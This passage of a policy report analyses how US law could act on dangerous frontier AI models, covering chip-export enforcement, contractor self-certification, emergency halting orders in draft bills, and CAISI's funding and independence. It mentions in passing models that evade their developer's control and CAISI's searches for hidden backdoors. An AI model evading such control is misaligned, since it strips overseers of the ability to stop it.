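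YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026), which draws on other outlets' reporting, adds that superiors told the agents to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler. It cautions that the order of events doesn't prove the lawyer's call caused the instruction. Nvidia says it contacted Commerce to provide information and help stop illegal shipments. In December, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) quoted a source who said cases "died inside Commerce", and reported that investigators had turned to the FBI.

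Part of the delay has an innocent explanation, since prosecutors often ask a regulator to hold off while they build a criminal case. According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), most of the damaging account comes from unnamed officials, and no charges were public as of December 1. The joint statement cites 17 people charged in six other semiconductor cases under Trump, so BIS can clearly do this work. But the Megaspeed listing was an administrative step that several departments supported, and Congress is still asking why it took so long.

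More than a year after BIS agents were on the site, there is still no public, independent count of the chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had told Bloomberg that he "counted every one", and Hashim and colleagues report that Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged him on this at a hearing in December. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its chips (CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026)). Malaysia's trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether a local Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported any, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026).

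More agents would not have fixed this case, since BIS had already found the suspicious customer and gained entry. The decision then rested with a few political appointees in one department. An AI law that used BIS as its verifier could reduce this danger by setting a deadline for a written decision after each inspection and automatically sending the file to a second department. It should also require officials to log any contact a company has with their superiors about an open case. CAISI could not substitute for these safeguards, because it answers to the same Secretary as BIS.

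### Defense contractors and NIST's security rules

The Pentagon has spent more than a decade enforcing a technical standard that NIST wrote and published in June 2015. The standard, Special Publication 800-171, tells contractors how to protect sensitive but unclassified government information on their own computers. Its second revision, which the Pentagon still uses, has 110 requirements, such as controlling who can log in and encrypting certain data. NIST also wrote the procedures for assessing whether contractors meet these requirements, but it doesn't inspect contractors itself.

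At first the Pentagon relied on trust. Its contracts required companies to meet the standard by December 31, 2017, and by accepting a contract, a company in effect declared that it had done so. In July 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the audited contractors had not consistently followed the requirements. Some lacked multifactor authentication or strong passwords. The contracting offices had not checked for compliance and did not always know which companies held the protected information.

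From November 2020, contractors had to score their own compliance and report the result to the Pentagon. A company starts at 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it fails, so scores can fall as low as −203. These scores are easy to compare, but contractors can easily make them up. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported 104 in January 2021. An outside consultant told it in July 2022 that its real score was −142, but it did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case under the False Claims Act, which punishes people who deceive the government for money.

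By then the Pentagon had decided that many companies needed an outside check. It announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in January 2020 with five levels, cut them to three in late 2021 after complaints about cost and complexity, and issued the final program rule in October 2024. CMMC requirements began to appear in contracts on November 10, 2025. Under the Pentagon's schedule, outside certification became a standard condition of many new contracts a year later, and the program applies fully from November 2028.

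| Level and method | Companies the Pentagon expects | Estimated cost to a small company |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, yearly self-assessment | 139,000 | $6,000 a year |
| Level 2, self-assessment | 4,000 | $37,000 over three years |
| Level 2, private assessor | 77,000 | $105,000 over three years |
| Level 3, government assessor | 1,500 | The cost of Level 2, plus a further assessment and extra security work |

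These figures leave out the cost of meeting the original 110 requirements, because the Pentagon assumes companies have already met them. The Pentagon estimated the program's total cost at about $4 billion a year.

Private assessors are scarce. Roughly 80 firms were authorized when the contract rule took effect in November 2025. If 77,000 companies each need an assessment every three years, those firms would have to complete about 25,700 a year, or about 320 each. The phased schedule spreads out the demand, but a good assessment takes several people days or weeks. Quality is also a concern, because the inspector general found in January 2025 that the Pentagon had not made sure assessment firms met every requirement before they were authorized.

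There are so few frontier developers that an AI law would not create such a queue. But judging whether a cluster ran an undeclared training job takes rarer skills than a CMMC assessment, and there is no course for learning them. A CMMC assessor compares a company with a fixed list, which a competent security professional can learn in a course.

The Pentagon's experience also shows that an enforcer may keep using an old standard after the technical body has updated it. NIST published the third revision of its standard in May 2024, but the Pentagon had already told contractors to stay with the second. Its contracts would otherwise have switched to the new edition automatically, before companies and assessors were ready. The decision was reasonable, and password rules don't change much in two years, but instructions for reading a training log would go out of date much faster.

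CMMC certificates also last too long to be a good model for AI. Each is valid for three years, though a company official must affirm every year that the company still complies. A developer could train a dozen large models in that time. It would make more sense to check each large run while the provider still has the logs, and to have the developer's officers sign a statement about that run. An officer who signed a false statement could then face a case like MORSECORP's, but only if the AI law made false statements punishable even when the company had no government contract.

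## Acting when an evaluation finds danger

A test result showing that a model is dangerous has no legal effect until an official with authority over the company issues an order based on it. The company can then ask a judge to cancel the order. The judge will mostly examine how the official reached the decision, so an agency with excellent evidence can still lose if it skipped a required step.

### From a score to an order

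Suppose CAISI finds that an unreleased model breaks into a practice copy of a hospital network in 30 of 100 attempts, and a regulation calls for action at 5%. An order that survives in court would usually come about like this:

1. CAISI records its finding, including the exact version of the model, the tools it had, the number of attempts and the uncertainty. Here the true success rate probably lies between 21% and 40%.
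2. The enforcing agency builds an evidence file, which lawyers call the administrative record. It holds everything the agency considered, including CAISI's logs and the company's objections.
3. The official in charge explains in writing why this capability meets the legal standard and why the restriction fits the danger.
4. The company sees the evidence and gets a chance to answer, beforehand if there is time and promptly afterwards if there isn't.
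5. A judge reads the file and the reasons.

Judges generally consider only the evidence the agency had when it decided and, since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), only the reasons it gave at the time. If the agency's lawyers think of a better reason during the lawsuit, the agency has to start again with a new order.

The agency can act before the company has a chance to respond, but it must still give the company that chance afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court let inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately because the owner could get a quick hearing afterwards. Giving a company a fair chance to respond is harder when the evidence is secret. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), an appeals court held that the government should have shown a Chinese-owned company the unclassified evidence against it before ordering it to sell wind farms near a Navy site. CAISI would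 likewise need a version of its evidence that it could show the company, such as the method and the logs of the model's attempts, even if some test questions stayed secret.

### How judges treat borrowed expertise

A court usually asks whether an order was "arbitrary or capricious". Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the agency must examine the relevant evidence and connect it logically to its choice. The Supreme Court held the same year, in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC*, that judges should defer most when an agency makes scientific predictions within its own specialty. An enforcing agency without testers of its own has less claim to that deference and must show that it used CAISI's expertise sensibly.

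BIS doesn't have to repeat CAISI's work. In *City of Tacoma v. FERC* (2006), an appeals court said that an agency may rely on another agency's expert opinion but must not adopt it blindly. If a company produced evidence that a new safeguard had cut the success rate from 30% to 2%, BIS could not simply cite CAISI's 30% figure. It would have to check the claim or send it back to CAISI.

When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets air quality standards, it must explain any important departure from its scientific advisory committee's advice. The committee recommended an annual limit of 13 to 14 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter, but in 2006 EPA kept the limit at 15. In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. EPA* (2009), a federal court sent the limit back to EPA because the agency had not adequately explained its decision.

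EPA did better in court over ozone. It set a limit of 75 parts per billion in 2008, although the committee had recommended 60 to 70. In *Mississippi v. EPA* (2013), the court upheld the health limit, partly because the committee had not made clear how much of its recommendation was science and how much was policy. CAISI therefore has a practical reason to keep its measurements apart from its views on acceptable risk. An official will find it harder to dismiss a measured result, such as "30 of 100 attempts", than a judgment that a model is too dangerous to release.

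Under *Loper Bright*, a court would decide for itself what "imminent" means in an AI statute.

### Emergency orders in the July FRONTIER text

The U.S. House of Representatives' July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes such a risk as "present or impending". Because this test applies to the risk rather than the harm, a model due for release next week could qualify even if nobody expected an attack for months.

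The definition of catastrophe is narrower and requires at least 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. A hacking model would also have to help with a cyberweapon in a way that is not otherwise publicly available, carry out an attack without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. A company whose model helped thieves empty bank accounts could argue that stolen money is not property damage.

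The Secretary could also issue narrower orders, such as letting security firms use a model while barring the public, or restricting it only until a particular safeguard is working. Narrow orders are useful when a model is good at hacking, because defenders can use the same ability to find and fix weaknesses. An order would normally cover fine-tuned copies and later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, but it could do little about open weights that people had already downloaded.

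The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment. The company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explained in writing that there was no time. The order would then run on this clock:

| Event | Latest day, counted from service of the provisional order |
|---|---|
| Company asks for a hearing | Day 10 |
| Secretary decides after the hearing | Day 40, or 30 days after the request if sooner |
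| Provisional order lapses | Day 45, or seven days after the hearing decision if sooner |
| Final order | Only while the provisional order is in force; lasts 90 days and is renewable on a new finding |

At the hearing, the Secretary must show "adequate evidence". Federal purchasing rules define that phrase as enough information to support a reasonable belief. This is a low bar, though a court might read the phrase differently here. The Secretary also chooses the hearing officer.

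A dangerous model could go back on sale if the Secretary missed the deadline by a single day. On day 46, the provisional order would already have lapsed, and the Secretary could no longer issue a final one. The text also forbids a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different. Congress could fix this by allowing one short extension.

Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order replaced it, except to hear claims that the law or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A Secretary with a grudge could therefore suspend a company's best model for up to 45 days and avoid most judicial review by never issuing a final order. Congress would receive a copy of the provisional order within three days, but that offers political protection at most.

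Once an order is final, the company can challenge it in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., under the usual "arbitrary or capricious" standard. The order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. Anyone who violates an emergency order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violator could go to prison for up to ten years.

The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before the formal finding, but only if the Secretary has published methods that bear on it. A Secretary who had published none could therefore issue an order without an assessment. That order would be easier to challenge, but the model might be off the market for weeks before a judge saw how little evidence supported the order. Requiring CAISI to publish methods and sign the assessment would close this gap.

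Smaller dangers are another problem because, as *Congress moves at tech pace* observes, the regulator would receive a lot of information but could act only on large events. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that companies must report involve no harm, such as the theft of a model's weights. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of one of the largest developers, but the text provides few powers between that and an emergency order.

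### SAFE, MONITOR and other drafts

According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI draft would let the Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately after enactment, while most other measures would wait 18 months. That sequence makes sense if a catastrophe could happen soon. But the earliest orders could have the weakest supporting evidence. The embedded evaluators and safety standards might not exist yet, so the Secretary would have to rely on CAISI's voluntary tests or the company's own.

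Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator would not need an emergency order to stop a model's first release, because the company would have to wait for approval. If an agency delays a decision unreasonably, the company can ask a court to force one, but the case could easily take longer than the model stays competitive.

| Bill | Trigger | Required consultation | Duration | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
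| FRONTIER, July text | Imminent catastrophic risk | Under Secretary, whose agreement is unnecessary | 45 days, then 90 at a time | Hearing at Commerce, then federal court in Washington |
| SAFE draft | Release that seems unacceptably dangerous | None described by Hashim and colleagues | No limit described | No special route described |
| MONITOR | No approval for the release | Testing by IVOs | Until approval | No special route described |

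If SAFE or MONITOR became law without its own appeal procedure, a company could normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act once the agency's decision was final. According to Hashim and colleagues, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also lets the government block dangerous models. Its deadlines may differ from those in the July version.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would instead let Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). It would also require companies to build the technical means to do so. That requirement is worth copying, since a company can't obey an order within hours if it has never practiced shutting a model down. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes a similar point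 about shutdown procedures and the evidence that should trigger them.

### OpenAI's deadline and the case for it

OpenAI published its framework, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on June 2, 2026. On June 18, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published Khan's clause-by-clause markup of it. Khan objects that under the framework CAISI could not block a release, and that a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, even if the cause was a lack of staff or hardware.

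Without the power to block, Khan writes, CAISI would in practice be a well-funded government red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) attached to a disclosure requirement. Publicity may restrain a company that cares about its reputation, but it would do less to restrain one that was losing a race and thought the finding was wrong. Khan objects to the deadline because permission is automatic when the regime fails, the reverse of what one would want when a mistake could be catastrophic. The deadline also gives companies a mild incentive to submit models when CAISI is busy, or to answer its questions slowly.

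The case for a deadline is stronger than this suggests. OpenAI wants developers to keep releasing improved versions and learning from their use, and it prefers several sources of expertise to a single gatekeeper. Khan accepts that it is legitimate to try to keep one government censor from standing between a company and its users. Without a deadline, an agency can also block a model without ever finding it dangerous, which leaves a court no finding to review.

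Removing such a default can cause delays, as it did with new chemicals. Until 2016, an American company could generally start making a new chemical if EPA did not act within its review period, normally 90 days. Congress then required EPA to decide on each chemical before production could begin. GAO later reported that from 2017 to 2022, EPA finished fewer than 10% of these reviews within 90 days. The change closed a gap, but EPA lacked the capacity to keep up.

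Drug trials have a better arrangement. A company can begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it files its plans, unless the Food and Drug Administration imposes a "clinical hold", which can also stop a trial already under way. OpenAI's framework sets a deadline too but doesn't provide for a hold. An AI law could add one by letting the enforcing agency pause the countdown at CAISI's request, with CAISI stating which tests remain and how long they will take. Khan's proposed extension would fit easily into this arrangement.

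Anthropic's position has been less consistent. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic published one modeled on aviation regulation, which would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. Khan calls this a "sharply different answer". In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than FRONTIER and might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

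### A safety board that can only recommend

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes, train wrecks and other transport accidents. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't order anyone to make them. When it sends the Secretary of Transportation a recommendation, the Secretary has 90 days to reply in writing with either a timetable for carrying it out or detailed reasons for refusing. The recommendation and the reply are both available to the public.

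By the board's own count, recipients have acted acceptably on roughly 80% of its recommendations. That is impressive for a body without enforcement powers. But the figure slightly overstates the board's success, because it excludes recommendations that are still open and gives a revised training manual the same weight as new equipment for every railroad in the country.

Automatic train-stopping systems show how the board can fail. In August 1969 two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The board began pressing for automatic train control the next year. It put the technology, now called positive train control, on its first list of most wanted improvements in 1990. Railroads and their regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, objected to the cost. Even after Congress required the system, the agency estimated that it would cost about 20 times what its safety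 benefits were worth.

Congress acted only after a collision in Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people in September 2008. Within weeks it passed a law requiring railroads to install the technology by 2015. It later extended the deadline, and the railroads finished in December 2020, half a century after the first recommendation. The NTSB counted more than 150 accidents in that time that the technology could have prevented. Those accidents killed more than 300 people.

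The duty to reply made the government explain itself, but it couldn't reduce the cost of following an expensive recommendation. CAISI's most important advice would often be expensive to follow too, since postponing a major release could cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars. A duty to reply would probably work best for small corrections.

Congress bars the use of NTSB accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies can cooperate with the board without helping plaintiffs build a case against them. Courts can still use the factual reports of individual investigators. Congress could similarly keep CAISI's reports out of private damages suits. But the protection couldn't cover a finding that the government bases an order on, because the company must be able to see that finding and challenge it.

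### Advice that agencies rarely dare to ignore

Wildlife agencies have much more influence, even though their opinions are formally advisory. Before a federal agency builds or approves a project that is likely to harm an endangered species, it must get a "biological opinion" from the Fish and Wildlife Service or its marine counterpart. The opinion states whether the project would jeopardize the species' survival and suggests changes. It also specifies how many animals the project may harm incidentally, and on what conditions.

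The last part gives the opinion most of its force, because an agency is exempt from the Endangered Species Act's penalties for harming protected animals only if it follows the conditions. If it ignores them, its employees risk fines and even prison.

*Bennett v. Spear* (1997) began when the Fish and Wildlife Service issued an opinion recommending minimum water levels in two reservoirs to protect two species of fish. Oregon ranchers and irrigation districts wanted the water and sued over the opinion. The government argued that they could challenge only the final decision by the agency that ran the reservoirs. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a court could review the opinion itself, because it had a "virtually determinative effect" and changed the other agency's legal position.

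Three years earlier, in *Dalton v. Specter*, the Court had refused to review a commission's recommendations on closing military bases because the President could accept or reject them. Under these two cases, CAISI can stay mostly out of court as long as its advice has no legal consequences, but once a finding exposes a company to penalties or protects it from them, CAISI will have to defend its tests before a judge.

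Congress could use the same mechanism for AI by giving developers some protection from liability if they follow CAISI's conditions, and removing that protection if they release a model against its findings. OpenAI's framework rejects "blanket safe harbors" but, as Khan points out, does not settle whether compliance would protect a company or only serve as evidence that it had been careful. The threat of liability would still do little to prevent a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the company.

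Near-binding advice can produce few vetoes. Malcom and Li (2015) examined 88,290 consultations that the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded from 2008 to 2015 and found no project that was stopped or extensively changed because the service concluded it would jeopardize a species. Perhaps agencies fix their plans early because they know what the service will say. The service may also avoid findings that would start a political fight. We can't tell these explanations apart from the count alone.

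The wildlife timetable is far too slow to copy. The rules allow 90 days for a formal consultation and another 45 for the opinion. People complain about this even in wildlife law, and a pending permitting bill, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), has a section on consultation timelines.

### A hypothetical case: ten days before release

Suppose one of the largest developers plans to release a model on day 10. On day 0, testers conclude that it can break into well-defended company networks without human help, and that this meets the legal definition of an imminent catastrophic risk. The company disagrees and still plans to release the model. In the table, a handover means that one party must pass something to another before the next step.

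| Arrangement | Source of the deadlines | Handovers | Key date | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | OpenAI's framework | 1 | None | Release |
| Advice the company must answer | FRONTIER's procedure between regular reports | 4 | Answer reaches Commerce by day 28 | Release |
| Advice a regulator must answer | NTSB's procedure | 2 | Answer by day 90 | Release |
| Emergency order at the Secretary's discretion | FRONTIER, plus an assumed three days for the Secretary | 5 | Order on day 6 | No release |
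| Binding determination | FRONTIER's 72-hour referral, with an automatic order | 2 | Order on day 3 | No release |

If CAISI can only advise, it tells the company what it found, and the company decides whether to release the model. The company would have to publish the finding and its response, but it could release the model at the same time. If the company agreed with CAISI, this would be the fastest arrangement, because the company could postpone the release the same afternoon. The administration's present framework might add pressure, but Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the government has not published it and that it is unclear which models it covers. An agency generally can't enforce an unpublished rule against a company that had no actual notice of its terms.

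A duty to answer does little here because the answer can come after the release. Under FRONTIER's procedure between regular reports, the company's formal answer can reach Commerce as late as 18 days after the release. Under the NTSB's 90-day deadline, it could arrive 80 days after the release. For this kind of advice to work, the law would have to forbid the release until the answer arrived. Under FRONTIER's procedure, that rule would delay the release in this example by up to 18 days.

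The emergency procedure is fast enough if everyone cooperates. The auditor refers the matter to the Secretary by day 3. The Secretary consults the Under Secretary, notifies the company, hears its reply and serves a provisional order on day 6. The company can ask for a hearing until day 16, and the Secretary must decide it by day 46. A final order must follow by day 51 and lasts until day 141 unless the Secretary renews it. The company can challenge that order in court.

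But the referral that begins FRONTIER's detailed emergency procedure is advice that the Secretary may ignore. The text sets no deadline for the Secretary to act on the referral or even answer it, so the Secretary can do nothing with it until day 11.

None of the bills would make a tester's finding bind the Secretary. If one did and kept the 72-hour limit, the order could arrive on day 3 after two handovers, only three days sooner than with a prompt Secretary. The larger benefit is that one official could no longer release the model by doing nothing. But CAISI would have to defend its test in the hearing and probably in court, and a testing error would stop a harmless product.

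A short automatic pause would avoid most of these problems. If CAISI found that a model exceeded a published danger level, the company would have to wait 14 days. During that time the Secretary could lift the pause or replace it with a provisional order, giving written reasons either way. The Secretary would remain in charge, as *Braidwood* probably requires. If the testers were wrong and the Secretary took all 14 days to find out, the company in this example would release its model four days late.

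## Funding, staffing and protecting the technical body

A 14-day pause based on a CAISI finding would work only if CAISI had testers free when the model arrived, enough computing power to run the tests, and someone in charge who could sign the result. It would also need to be able to report results that a company or the White House disliked. In 2026 CAISI was short of money, lost two directors in three months and stopped publishing most of its work.

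### Money and people

Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the total for the year closer to $15 million, because CAISI also received a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernizing technology.

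Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work and can't give companies orders either, but it has far more money. The Associated Press story on ABC News reports that CAISI's allocation is about an eighth of the British budget, while Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. The two ratios imply similar British budgets, since eight times $10 million is $80 million and six times $15 million is $90 million.

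CAISI currently seems to have a few dozen staff, but this can only be estimated from AISI's size. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, and the website AI Directory reports that over 100 of AISI's employees are technical. CAISI's staff have a strong reputation in Washington, but one of the best known, the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, left in the summer of 2026.

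The difference in resources may already affect results. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, the companies' safety documents listed several weaknesses that AISI had found but none from CAISI. This is suggestive, though companies choose whom to credit and CAISI may have reported its findings privately.

A bigger budget would not fully solve the hiring problem, because pay for most federal employees is capped at a little under $200,000. According to *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice that limit, and senior researchers earn five times as much or more. Some also own shares in a company they would be testing and would have to sell them or stay out of its evaluations.

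The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out its "AI readiness" tasks under the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. That is more than eight times its appropriation and about what Britain spends.

### The workload of testing each release

The Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on June 16, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on the model's abilities, safeguards and security, is dated July 8, 22 days later. A narrower test can be much faster. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on July 16, and CAISI and AISI published a joint preliminary report on its hacking abilities a week later (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)).

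The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) counts more than 40 CAISI evaluations by June. It describes them all as published, but the total probably includes private tests of unreleased models. If most came after the first joint tests with Britain in late 2024, CAISI was completing about two a month.

At 22 days each, 24 full evaluations a year would take 528 days of testing, so an average of about 1.45 would be under way at any time. That sounds manageable, but releases don't arrive evenly. If they came at random, the chance of having four or more evaluations under way at once would be

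1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6), with m = 1.45,

or about 6%. That is roughly three weeks a year. If each evaluation needed six people, four at once would need 24, which could be most of CAISI's technical staff.

The real overlap is probably worse, because companies often release models in response to one another. In June and July 2026, officials had to deal with Mythos and Fable, GPT-5.6, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. A full evaluation would also use up most of the 30-day window in the June order. Evaluating GLM-5.2 took 22 days, even though CAISI could download it and needed nobody's permission.

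If CAISI spent its $15 million only on 24 evaluations, it would have $625,000 for each. But NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also assigns it security guidelines, research with companies, comparisons of American and foreign systems, searches for hidden backdoors, and advocacy against foreign regulation.

The SAFE AI Act would require even more people. Putting six government evaluators inside each of about five frontier developers would take about 30 people, not counting staff to test Chinese models. Private auditors would take on some of this work, but Commerce would then need staff to check the auditors.

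### How the center lost its directors and its public reports

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. The White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced him.

CAISI had renegotiated its older testing agreements to fit the Secretary's instructions by the time it announced new ones in May, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Later that month, Commerce removed the section describing the new agreements from its website without giving a reason.

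A week after Trump signed the June 2 order on frontier models, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's summary of the Journal story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, adds that CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave CAISI's existing work to a new group.

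The administration reasonably worried that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but CAISI could still have published a score and a summary of its methods.

Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House on June 26, before the questions from Congress that the Associated Press dates to August. Budd (2026) called the NSA's cybersecurity expertise critical and asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI keep working alongside other agencies and, "to the extent possible", publish its research. He argued that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid insecure Chinese models.

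CAISI still released some findings during the pause. It published the GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17, nine days after the date on the report, and the Kimi K3 findings on July 23. Both models were Chinese, and anyone could download them or would soon be able to. The British institute also had the Kimi K3 results, which would have made them harder to suppress.

Fall resigned on July 20, between those two publications, after three months in the job (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). According to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), NIST director Arvind Raman also became acting director of CAISI.

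On August 4 Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its unpredictable treatment of new models and its opaque standards for judging their risks (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Nine days later Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick to justify, by September 1, the leadership changes, the deleted web page and the blocked reports. Khanna (2026) says the White House ousted both Fall and Burns, although Commerce confirmed Fall's departure as a resignation.

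Khanna also raised reports that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. In its own Action Plan, the administration had told CAISI to study both and to publish the results "as appropriate", wording that left officials free to publish nothing.

In October, the day after news broke that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the White House to give the center enough money and expertise to keep up with new models (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). On November 8 the Associated Press reported that officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The administration does not seem to have reversed course since. In late November the center's web page still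 featured the July assessment of GLM-5.2 as news.

### Whether the testers should be close to the President

Critics of the White House arrangement told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has published evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it because they can't compare an edited finding with the unreleased original.

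Supporters expect that a closer relationship with the President would bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of early summer give them a good argument. Commerce imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and access to both was cut off. CAISI seems to have done its testing days earlier, but its results apparently had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer. Treasury Secretary Bessent and the President's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed Commerce to reopen access.

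In Britain, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and AISI works with the national cybersecurity agency.

There is less evidence of the promised money. Lutnick invited the two White House officials to help run the center around April. FedScoop reported that one of them, Kratsios, told a House committee in July that recruiting talented people for temporary government service "does require resources". The center's allocation was still $10 million in November. Prominence that depends on a few officials may not last. The Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority, as Stan notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, so a president could dissolve it.

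CAISI can have access to the White House without giving it control over reports. A law could have CAISI brief the President's advisers on the same day it sends a finding to the enforcing agency, and forbid the advisers to edit the finding or hold it back. An informal reporting line is a poor way to get the benefits of access because it leaves no record of who asked for a change to a finding.

### What the bills would pay for

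Congress normally funds an agency in two steps. An authorization sets what the agency may receive, and a separate appropriation provides the money. The figures for the bills below are all authorizations, so CAISI could receive much less.

| Proposal | Money | Hiring | Who controls the leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI in 2026 | Up to $10 million, plus a loan | Ordinary federal limits for most staff | Secretary of Commerce, in practice with the White House |
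| Great American AI Act | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees | Technical experts can earn more than the normal federal scale | Secretary appoints the director |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year for 2027–2032 | Limited number of "critical technical experts" | No protection from removal |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | No authorization; very limited fees | No special authority | Secretary appoints the Under Secretary |
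| FAS laboratory, pilot version | A few tens of millions a year | Outside federal pay limits | An outside organization runs it under contract |

The Great American AI Act, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes it, would provide the most funding of the three bills, more than IFP's estimate. The director could offer technical experts salaries closer to those in industry. Auditors and large frontier developers would also pay fees.

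Charging AI companies fees would make the testers less dependent on yearly appropriations but more dependent on the companies they oversee. The Food and Drug Administration funds much of its drug review this way. Congress renews the fees every five years, after the agency negotiates with drug companies over terms such as review times. With only about five AI companies paying, each could have considerable influence in similar negotiations. Setting the fees by a formula in the law, perhaps based on what each company spends on computing, would give them less to bargain over.

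The House Science Committee unanimously passed H.R. 9363 with $20 million a year in funding. Its sponsor, Obernolte, called the amount insufficient. He offered and then withdrew two amendments, one to raise it to $100 million and one to remove the cap on technical experts. According to Transformer, a House rule kept the bill from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Brian Babin, the Science Committee's chairman, promised to work on the figure later.

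Doubling the appropriation to $20 million would help CAISI do its present job, but that is less than a quarter of IFP's estimate. Writing CAISI into law would make it harder to abolish, but nobody tried to abolish it in 2026. Instead, the White House removed its director and officials stopped its reports. Under H.R. 9363, CAISI "may" publish its results, so officials could still tell it not to.

The July FRONTIER Act has the opposite weakness. It would give a new Under Secretary many duties, but it creates the office only in one line of its definitions, authorizes no money and grants no special hiring power. The Under Secretary would still have only 180 days to write the first rules, and borrowing staff from CAISI would leave CAISI with fewer people to test models.

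This is a fair criticism of the text, though Congress could fix it without changing the rest of the bill. It is unclear whether Trahan's November revision does so. Hashim and colleagues list it among the bills that would create a regulator in Commerce, but creating a regulator doesn't guarantee it a budget or competitive salaries. Congress should settle both before the 180 days begin.

The administration could also act without waiting for these bills. IFP suggests moving money from elsewhere in NIST or using a Commerce fund for nonrecurring expenses. Either source could pay for computers this year but would be a poor basis for hiring permanent staff, because the money might not be there next year.

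### A laboratory outside the civil service

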